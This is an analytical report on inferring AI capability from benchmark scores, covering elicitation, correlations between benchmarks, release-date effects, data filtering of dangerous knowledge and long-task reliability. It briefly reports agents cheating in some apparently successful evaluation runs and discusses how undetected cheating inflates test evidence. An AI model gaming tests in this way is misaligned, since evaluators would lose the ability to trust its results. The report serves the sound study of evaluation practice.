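A success without cheating sets a lower bound on a model's skill. A failure sets an upper bound only if the elicitation was strong, because a capable model might also fail under weak elicitation.

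Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have a skill or to lack it. If it has the skill, it passes the test 90% of the time with strong elicitation and 30% of the time with weak elicitation. If it lacks the skill, it passes 2% of the time by luck, or 20% of the time if it can cheat without getting caught. These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the two kinds of error work:

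| Test conditions | Chance that it has the skill after a pass | Chance that it has the skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation, no cheating | 98% | 9% |
| Weak elicitation, no cheating | 94% | 42% |
| Strong elicitation, undetected cheating | 82% | 11% |

Weak elicitation barely weakens a pass as evidence that the model has a capability, but it means that a failure only lowers the estimated probability of that capability from 50% to 42%. Undetected cheating mainly weakens the evidence from passes.

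Showing that a model can't do something dangerous depends heavily on good elicitation, while inferring general capability from a high score depends more on ruling out contamination and cheating. A developer who makes both arguments about one model needs to do both kinds of checking.

A lower bound also applies only to the task and tools tested. One success in six attempts shows that a model can sometimes do the task with those tools. That may be worrying if the task is a step towards a weapon and an attacker can keep trying. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model could run a long project alone.

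For the most capable models, a narrow result usually supports the conclusion that the model is "at least this capable". If a genuine virology score matches Opus 4.5's, and the other three premises hold, the model's general capability is probably at or above Opus 4.5's level. Testers may be unable to judge how far above if the test was too easy or the elicitation was weak. A low score supports an "at most this capable" conclusion only after testers have tried hard to raise it.

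Cheating can also make two tests appear to confirm each other. A model that is good at finding bugs in test environments might score highly on both a cyber test and a set of long software tasks without doing the intended work in either. The scores would rise together, which would look like evidence of a shared cause. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its long tasks. Anyone who uses a second test to confirm a striking narrow result should read the records of the successful runs on both tests.

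## Whether one general factor underlies benchmark scores

Even a perfectly valid virology score can't be used to infer a model's skill in law or software unless skills in these fields tend to go together, which is the shared-cause premise. Researchers can test part of this premise without knowing how models work, by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and checking whether a single number per model, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences in scores.

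One general factor underlies benchmark scores across models released over several years. However, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make scores on most pairs of benchmarks rise together. Among models released at about the same time, a high score on one benchmark is a weaker sign of a high score on another.

### Components and factors

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, of 1. A score of 2 then means two standard deviations above average, whatever the benchmark's original units.

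In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted average of the columns that varies most from model to model. Its share of the total variance measures how much of the table it captures. For twelve unrelated benchmarks, the share would be about a twelfth, or 8%. If every pair correlated at 0.79, it would be (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 81%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way to express a high average correlation, and the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

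Factor analysis divides each score into a part that the benchmarks share and a part that belongs to one benchmark alone. With a single factor, the equation for benchmark *j* is:

score_j = λ_j × F + e_j

*F* is the AI model's level on the factor. The loading λ is how strongly the factor affects the score, and *e* is everything else that affects it, including skills only this benchmark tests and quirks such as an odd answer format. The predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

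Principal component analysis has no *e* term, so, as Kearns points out, it in effect assumes that benchmarks have no errors of their own. Percentages from principal component analysis and factor analysis aren't directly comparable, because factor analysts often report a share of the common variance (the part that benchmarks share) rather than of the total.

Neither method shows what produces the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows a distinction from the dispute over human intelligence. A general factor may be a real capacity that makes scores rise together, or it may only summarise the fact that they do. If each test draws on many small abilities, and tests share some of them, the same factor could appear without any single general capacity.

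### How strongly benchmarks correlate

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers began looking for the same pattern in language models once there were enough models to compare.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Correlations between task scores were largely positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), accounted for about 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. This bears on the shared-cause premise because a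 single change in training may improve some abilities and worsen others.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong general factor in a much larger sample. It compared the scores of 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face on twelve tests, after removing many near-copies. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.35 to 0.99. The average correlation was 0.73, while the usual average for people is 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

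That doesn't necessarily mean ability is more general in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac note that models don't get tired during a test of a thousand questions, so their scores contain less noise. The tests were also fairly similar. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large battery of multiple-choice exams, and the three general-knowledge tests among them correlated at 0.98 or more.

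Epoch AI has since compared more varied benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though Epoch AI's description of its method reverses these two figures. The two are close, as you would expect if something general accounted for much of the correlation.

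The correlation for any single pair of benchmarks can be very uncertain, since Epoch AI requires only five models in common. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98. The median over many pairs is more reliable.

A correlation of 0.73 sounds high, but it leaves a lot open about any one model. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average on one test. If scores follow bell curves and the relation is a straight line, then on a second test:

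expected score = 0.73 × 2 = 1.46

residual spread = √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68

The model will probably do well on the second test, but less exceptionally than on the first. About 95% of such models would score between 0.1 and 2.8 standard deviations above average, and 98% would beat the average. Even with a correlation this strong, only about 21% would again score at least two standard deviations above average, so an outstanding virology score would usually not be followed by equally outstanding results elsewhere.

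### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Later studies have found between one and eight factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found one, while Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it covers, in units of one benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it covers more variance than a single benchmark. Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same shape and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from those tables. Another rule adds factors until they cover a chosen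 share of the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity (Hull method) | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

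The number of factors can depend on the rule used to choose it, even when the data stay the same. Zhu's first component had a size of 9.53 and the second 0.91. Random data would give a second component of up to 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only the first. A different criterion, which adds factors only when the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity, gave four factors for the same table.

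The result of parallel analysis also depends on the number of models. In a small sample, unrelated tests can look related by chance, so the threshold for a second factor is high. With thousands of models, the threshold falls towards 1 and weaker factors pass, which is probably part of why Kearns kept five factors and Zhu only one. Ilić and Gignac cite evidence that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time, and in their own data the single factor it indicated fitted poorly. They got an acceptable fit only after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowing for a few pairs of nearly identical tests.

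The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are more compatible with a general factor than they look. Their method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. Zhu explains that this assumption spreads a strong general factor across several dimensions. Maimon and colleagues chose eight to balance statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and they don't regard it as the only correct number.

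A general factor alone appears to leave out some of what each benchmark measures. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 open models. The results favoured a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure scored 0.95 at predicting held-out answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a general factor alone scored 0.90. Separate factors with no general one predicted the answers about as well but explained the correlations in the data less well. Many of the models are variants of the same few originals, so such results are less precise than they look.

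If Hardy and colleagues are right, a high score can come from the general factor, the benchmark's own factor, or both. The small model described earlier, which was excellent at virology and little else, would get its score mainly from the virology factor.

### How much of the factor is the calendar

The release-date effect is the part of a correlation that arises because newer models score higher on nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this effect inflates correlations between benchmarks whose results cover many years. Its data on METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Epoch AI adds in *benchmark scores are well correlated* that the effect helps explain some high correlations even on benchmarks where current models differ.

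Krakauer's data illustrate the effect. When all the models on four older benchmarks went into one analysis, the first component accounted for about 93% of the variance. Krakauer also analysed each period separately:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
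| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened because models that reason before they answer introduced a second kind of ability. That may be true, but four models are too few to show it. Even if four tests were unrelated, the first component across four models would typically explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance. As models approach a benchmark's maximum score, the remaining differences are also mostly noise, which lowers correlations whether or not models have specialised. It is safer to conclude that pooling models from different years can produce a stronger factor than appears within one period.

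Zhu tested the effect on newer models and more varied tasks, using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The same organisation ran every test in the same way, which removes one source of noise. Four "economic" benchmarks cover professional work products, command-line tasks and two kinds of multi-step tool use, one of them in banking. The other eight cover science, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu's main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

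Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu extracted three factors to compare their sizes, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Both sets of scores came from Artificial Analysis, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

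Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the upward trend over release date from each benchmark's scores and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The 95% interval for that drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the true effect of the adjustment could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported that the result just missed it. With one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the sample fell to 89 and the first factor's share dropped by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

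The general factor remained in both cases, and parallel analysis still kept one factor after the date adjustment. Newer models are better, so subtracting the date trend removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing. The adjusted figures are right for comparing models of the same age, but they would understate the general improvement between 2024 and 2026.

Zhu also checked whether the other benchmarks could predict an economic benchmark that the analysis hadn't seen:

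| Basis of the prediction | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 0.771 |
| Several factors from the other eleven | 0.808 |

A simple average of the scores predicts much better than release timing and scale, so the scores contain general information beyond those two variables. Using several factors improves prediction slightly further. Zhu's interval for that improvement excludes zero, but the improvement appears only with linear methods, which fitted best, and reverses with methods based on decision trees.

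These figures overstate how well a narrow result would predict other scores. The predictions used eleven benchmarks, including the other three economic ones, whereas someone with only virology results has scores from one field. Zhu didn't withhold all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test of whether academic scores predict agentic work. Some models also scored far from their predictions. On the professional tasks, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell furthest below.

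### Adjusting for size instead

Kearns had earlier asked a similar question about model size, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of reasoning puzzles. Developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Most developers of the leading closed models don't, so Zhu used release dates instead.

The average correlation between the puzzle groups was 0.64. After Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, it fell to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of groups became slightly negative. Most of the average correlation remained, so model size can't fully explain it.

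Before the adjustment for size, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and Kearns argues that it was largely a proxy for size. In the final model, which includes size and allows for scores that level off near their limits, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a version that allowed for the levelling off and left out size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the assumed shape of the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size.

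### Two models released in the same month

The partial-correlation formula estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models with the same release date:

r_adjusted = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

Here *x* and *y* are the two test scores and *t* is the release date. If the two tests correlate at 0.73, and each correlates with release date at 0.71 (the square root of Zhu's 0.505), the result is (0.73 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.45.

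This calculation is only an illustration because its inputs come from different data sets. The 0.73 is Epoch AI's median across pairs of benchmarks, while the 0.71 is the date correlation for Zhu's first factor, not for any single benchmark. The result is also sensitive to the date correlation. It would be 0.58 if that correlation were 0.6, and 0.25 if it were 0.8.

Krakauer found a smaller effect after removing a straight-line date trend from five benchmarks. All ten pairs still correlated positively, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. These benchmarks correlated more strongly than Epoch AI's to begin with, and only 19 models had scores on all five. So 0.45 could well be too low, but it shows how much a correlation across models from different years may overstate the correlation among models released around the same time.

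| | Models from several years (r = 0.73) | Models from the same date (r = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected second score for a model at 2 on the first test | 1.46 | 0.91 |
| Residual spread | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Chance that this model also reaches 2 on the second test | 21% | 11% |
| Chance that the better of two random models on the first test is also better on the second | 76% | 65% |

Each column measures scores in standard deviations within its own group of models. A coin toss would give 50% in the last row.

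On the same assumptions, a model's release date predicts its score on the second test almost as well as its score on the first does. The typical prediction error is 0.68 standard deviations using only the first score, 0.70 using only the release date, and 0.63 using both. Much of the information a virology score seems to give about a model's other abilities may therefore already be available from its release date.

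*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 between 34 leading models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software. The 95% prediction interval is 16.2 points either way, so a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench could score anywhere from about 66% to 99% on GPQA. The results also differ systematically by developer. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the GPQA score predicted from their SWE-bench results, while Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds a second component of borderline significance alongside the general one.

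If a new model beats a two-year-old one in virology, it is very probably better at law and programming too, but the release dates alone would have supported that conclusion. A narrow win over a rival released the same month is weak evidence of which model is better at other tasks. A large lead is stronger evidence. With an adjusted correlation of 0.45, a model two standard deviations ahead of its rival on one test has about a 76% chance of being ahead on another.

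## Why benchmark scores rise together

Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether the scores have a common source, because two very different processes would produce the same correlations. Epoch AI describes these processes as two possible worlds, a "deep" one and a "contingent" one.

In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

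AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

### The same scores in both worlds

A single equation can describe a model's score on test *j* in either world:

score_j = B + u_j

In the deep world, *B* is the model's underlying ability and *u* is what is specific to the test. In the contingent world, *B* is the developer's budget of money, computing power and staff, and *u* is how far the developer favoured that skill over others. If *B* accounts for 73% of the variance in every score and the *u* terms are unrelated, any two scores correlate at 0.73 in both worlds. Collecting more scores of the same kind therefore wouldn't help distinguish the two worlds.

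The two worlds produce different scores when a developer changes its priorities. Suppose a developer trains a model hard on virology and the virology score rises by 10 points. In the deep world, this can only happen if *B* rises, so the law and programming scores rise too. In the contingent world, only the virology term changes, so the other scores stay the same. A virology score can still predict a law score in the contingent world, but only for models whose developers divided their effort in the usual way, so the resemblance premise matters much more there.

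The truth is probably between these extremes, so it's more useful to ask how much of an improvement in one skill carries over to others.

### Epoch AI's second component

In Epoch AI's principal component analysis of the scores behind the ECI, the first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. The second component had large positive weights on agentic tests such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). Epoch AI named the second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

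Anthropic has a reputation for concentrating on agentic coding. If that work had raised a single ability, its models should have become exceptional at advanced mathematics too, and they didn't. This complicates the inference from a dangerous skill to general agency, because two models with the same general score could differ in agentic strength, the ability the inference is meant to predict.

Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. The second component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate how alike one developer's models are. Even if the second component is real, there could still be a large shared ability alongside it.

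### What developers spend money on

Developers' spending may be better evidence. Epoch AI points out that developers invest heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries. These are simulated tasks in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. If practice in any domain improved performance in every other, developers could save a lot of money by training only in the cheapest one.

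But even with this spending, a good deal of skill could still carry over between tasks. A bank might pay for a few extra points on banking tasks even if most of a model's banking skill came from other training. Varied practice might also be the best way to raise a general ability, so developers would buy many environments in the deep world as well.

Epoch AI's study of whether progress has sped up offers a rough check. Epoch AI fitted trends to the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML. Two lines fitted each of the first three best, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best.

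WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these. If so, a change in working conditions was enough to lose the speed-up even though WeirdML is a coding test, which favours the contingent world. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration.

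### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack software is the best-known example of a dangerous skill that seems to have come from general improvement. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported a sudden jump in this ability. The model wrote working exploits for Firefox 181 times in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two. They said they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

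If that is right, Mythos Preview fits the shared-cause premise, because its high cyber score came from broader progress. Anthropic is also much better placed than outsiders to know what it trained the model to do.

A model can learn a lot about security without explicit training in attacks, since ordinary coding practice includes finding and fixing bugs. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Exploits are programs, so here coding skill carries over to a closely related task. We can infer little from this about whether progress in coding would also make a model good at virology or at managing a month-long project.

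Some outsiders doubt this explanation. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a self-described highly speculative post, beren (2026) suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning very well because it's far easier to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. beren also cites the model's uneven gains, which were huge in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. On this view, a larger model brings modest gains in many areas, and targeted training produces the unusually large gains in a few.

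A model can improve unevenly without targeted practice. Errors compound over long tasks, so a model that became somewhat more reliable at each step could improve greatly at writing long exploits but only modestly at short tasks. The post also says that Anthropic never stated where the skills came from, but Carlini and colleagues had done so four days earlier, and their first-hand account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

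Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a general-purpose model with no specific cyber training, and says that any cyber skill probably reflects general gains. Consistent with this, Opus 5 was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But it was substantially worse at exploiting vulnerabilities than Claude Mythos 5, even though Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart and they were comparable on many general evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the difference partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have more of some general ability that most of the general tests don't measure.

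Anthropic has also tried to break the link between cyber ability and other skills. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Other skills improved, with accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rising from 57.1% for Opus 4.6 to 80.6% for Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Cyber ability stayed about the same, according to thezvi's reading of the results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. This pattern is consistent with the efforts having worked, but confirming that would require a comparison with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without them.

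### Removing one skill and watching the rest

Researchers have made that comparison with smaller models. They train one model on a full dataset and another on the same data with one subject removed, then test both on many subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). Their stronger filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. They tested the models on questions about potentially dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so the researchers made one version without the questions that models could answer from the options alone, and a second in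 which the models never saw the options side by side.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, which is more precise than dropping whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as a model trained normally with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

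In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) made skills removable after training. They gave a network small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The virology module learned from all the virology text, and the shared core learned from about half of it. Switching off the module removed most of the network's virology-specific skill. Each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text.

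A fourth experiment used models that read protein sequences instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Result for the removed skill | Result for other skills |
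|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Chance level when options weren't shown together | No observed loss in unrelated skills |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | About chance on two medical exams | No noticeable loss, even in biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Gap from the full model widened with size | Gap stayed small |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 36% of the normal gain from a larger model | 99% of the normal gain |

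These results rule out the pure form of the deep world, at least for knowledge. Roland and colleagues could remove knowledge of either virology or cybersecurity without removing the other. The separation probably isn't limited to very small models, because in the last three studies the removed skill fell further behind as models grew. But even 5 billion parameters is far fewer than leading models have, and the tests covered prediction and short questions rather than long tasks.

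As the filtered protein models grew, they still got 36% of the normal improvement on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), so part of the skill must have come from other proteins. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about dangerous biology. They lacked the facts but could still read and apply them, which suggests that knowledge is fairly separable and that the ability to use it is more general.

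Closely related subjects are harder to separate. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strict filter for biology also removed Wikipedia articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The paper's alternative, which assigns biology to its own set of parameters, gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping everything else. Some trade-off remained, as you would expect if related subjects overlap a good deal.

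Unlearning, which tries to remove a skill from a finished model, breaks the link less reliably. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It lowered the biology scores about as well as filtering did, and it also stopped models from using passages supplied to them. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon restored the knowledge. The same training had no effect on the filtered models, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on dangerous biology. An unlearned model may therefore have more skill in the domain than its score suggests.

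### Training one skill upwards

Filtering lowers one score and leaves the others unchanged. If a developer could raise one score without raising the others, that would do more to weaken the argument from a dangerous skill to general agency.

Maiwald and colleagues took protein models trained without viral proteins and trained them further on those proteins. Fully recovering the missing ability cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. In the 650-million-parameter model, the extra training closed a gap in viral prediction error of about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), while errors on other proteins rose only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 nats.

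Chat models are very different from protein models and have learned far more that a new skill could build on. beren reports that reinforcement learning can easily bring small chat models to levels that once required more than a trillion parameters, on basically any task a developer chooses. That would make narrow experts easy to produce. However, beren gives no figures, and also reports that practice on logic puzzles carries over surprisingly well to olympiad mathematics. How far a skill spreads may depend on what is practised, and memorising facts about viruses would probably spread less than practice at checking one's own reasoning.

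### Where the usual correlation fails

Correlations found on general-purpose models are a poor guide to models whose developers gave one domain special treatment.

If a chat model had heavy extra training in hacking, that training is enough to explain a high cyber score, just as training on proteins explains a protein model's skill with them. If virology was filtered out of a model's training data, a low virology score may reflect only the filter, and the model may do much better with a search tool. Bengio and colleagues note that filters for very large datasets make errors, so a model may still score well on a subject that its developer reports filtering out.

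Distilled models learn by imitating another model's outputs, so what they learn depends on which outputs they see. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which a new model learned from a teacher that had unlearned a skill. The student did about as well as a model trained only on harmless data. A student trained mainly on its teacher's virology answers could presumably match the teacher in virology but fall far behind it elsewhere.

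Safeguards can produce a similar pattern without changing the underlying skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable's prevent it from doing certain biology and cyber tasks. A low score for Fable on those tasks could mean that the safeguards worked.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these descriptions fits a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material, and mentions filtering only in general terms. Developers know much more about their own models, so before inferring general capability from a virology score, they could at least check whether any stage of training specifically added or removed virology material, or rewarded virology performance.

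### A test of an unusual skill

Epoch AI proposes a test that could distinguish the two worlds, using a benchmark of something unusual that no model has seen in training. In the deep world, scores should follow the general component, as they do on ordinary benchmarks, whereas in the contingent world they should have little relation to it, because no developer has worked on that skill.

On such a test, the release-date effect would be useful instead of misleading. If newer models did better at a skill that nobody had trained, the improvement must have carried over from something else.

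A suitable skill is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them. A researcher who picked from well-known unusual tests could therefore end up with the ones where general ability helps least.

Existing tests meet only part of the requirement. WeirdML has odd conditions, and its weight on the general component is 0.26, close to the 0.30 of the science benchmark GPQA. Models that are good elsewhere therefore tend to be good at WeirdML too, even though its scores didn't speed up with the others. But developers train heavily on code, so WeirdML may not be unusual enough. Previously unknown software bugs make an uncontaminated test, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because a model can't have memorised a bug that nobody had found, but finding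 bugs is also too close to ordinary programming. A game or notation system invented after the models' release might be a better candidate.

The test would also need many models. Suppose the correlation among models of the same age were 0.45, as in the earlier illustration. With 10 models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.84, which is compatible with either case. With 30, it would run from 0.11 to 0.70. That would rule out a correlation of zero, but the true correlation could still be anywhere from very weak to fairly strong.

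## Whether short tasks predict long ones

A virology score could reflect a general ability and still reveal little about how a model handles long projects. The reach premise is that whatever lets a model answer hard questions also lets it plan and finish work that takes days. There was good reason to doubt this in early 2025. Models did very well on exam-style problems, but METR noted that they couldn't reliably handle even low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Models have improved a great deal since then, and short tests have predicted some of those gains much better than others.

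### How errors compound

A long task is partly a chain of short ones, so skill at single steps ought to matter. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then pⁿ, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
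|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the length of the task a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes the achievable task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues, whose running-total experiment separated execution from planning, use this arithmetic to argue that progress on short benchmarks can seem to slow while progress on long tasks speeds up.

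The formula supports the reach premise, but it also shows why a short test may be too coarse to use. On 100 single-step questions, a model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. If both get perfect scores, the test doesn't distinguish them, even though the second can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

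Real tasks depart from the formula, most obviously because people and models can fix their mistakes. If a model fixes nine errors out of ten, only a tenth of its errors remain. A model with 99% accuracy per step could then manage about 690 steps instead of 69. A test of single steps doesn't measure the ability to fix mistakes.

Recovering from mistakes probably explains some of the most impressive results. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a giant game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Their work wasn't perfect, but it was better than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest. Cotra stresses that these jobs were very well specified. A programmer can test a compiler by compiling programs with it, so many mistakes show up quickly and can be fixed before they build up.

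Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate when the record of earlier turns contained their own mistakes. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. For example, if one uncorrected error raised the error rate from 1% to 3% per step, the number of steps a model could then complete with a 50% chance of making no further error would fall from 69 to 23.

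The steps in a real task also differ in difficulty. If a project has 200 routine steps, each of which a model gets right 99.9% of the time, and one design decision that it gets right half the time, the model's overall chance of success is 41%. Perfecting every routine step would raise that to only 50%. If a short test contains nothing like the design decision, improvement on the test will be weak evidence of improvement on the project.

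### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the idea of compounding to METR's original data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like radioactivity, with a half-life equal to the 50% time horizon:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

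Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the half-life. Under this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord found that the model fitted METR's research and engineering tasks well. He took this to suggest that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task. He left open whether the same pattern holds for other kinds of task.

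METR instead fits the S-shaped curve described earlier. The two agree at the 50% horizon by construction but differ a great deal far beyond it, as GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes shows:

| Time a human expert needs | Success on METR's fitted curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
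| 40 hours | 9% | Less than 0.001% |

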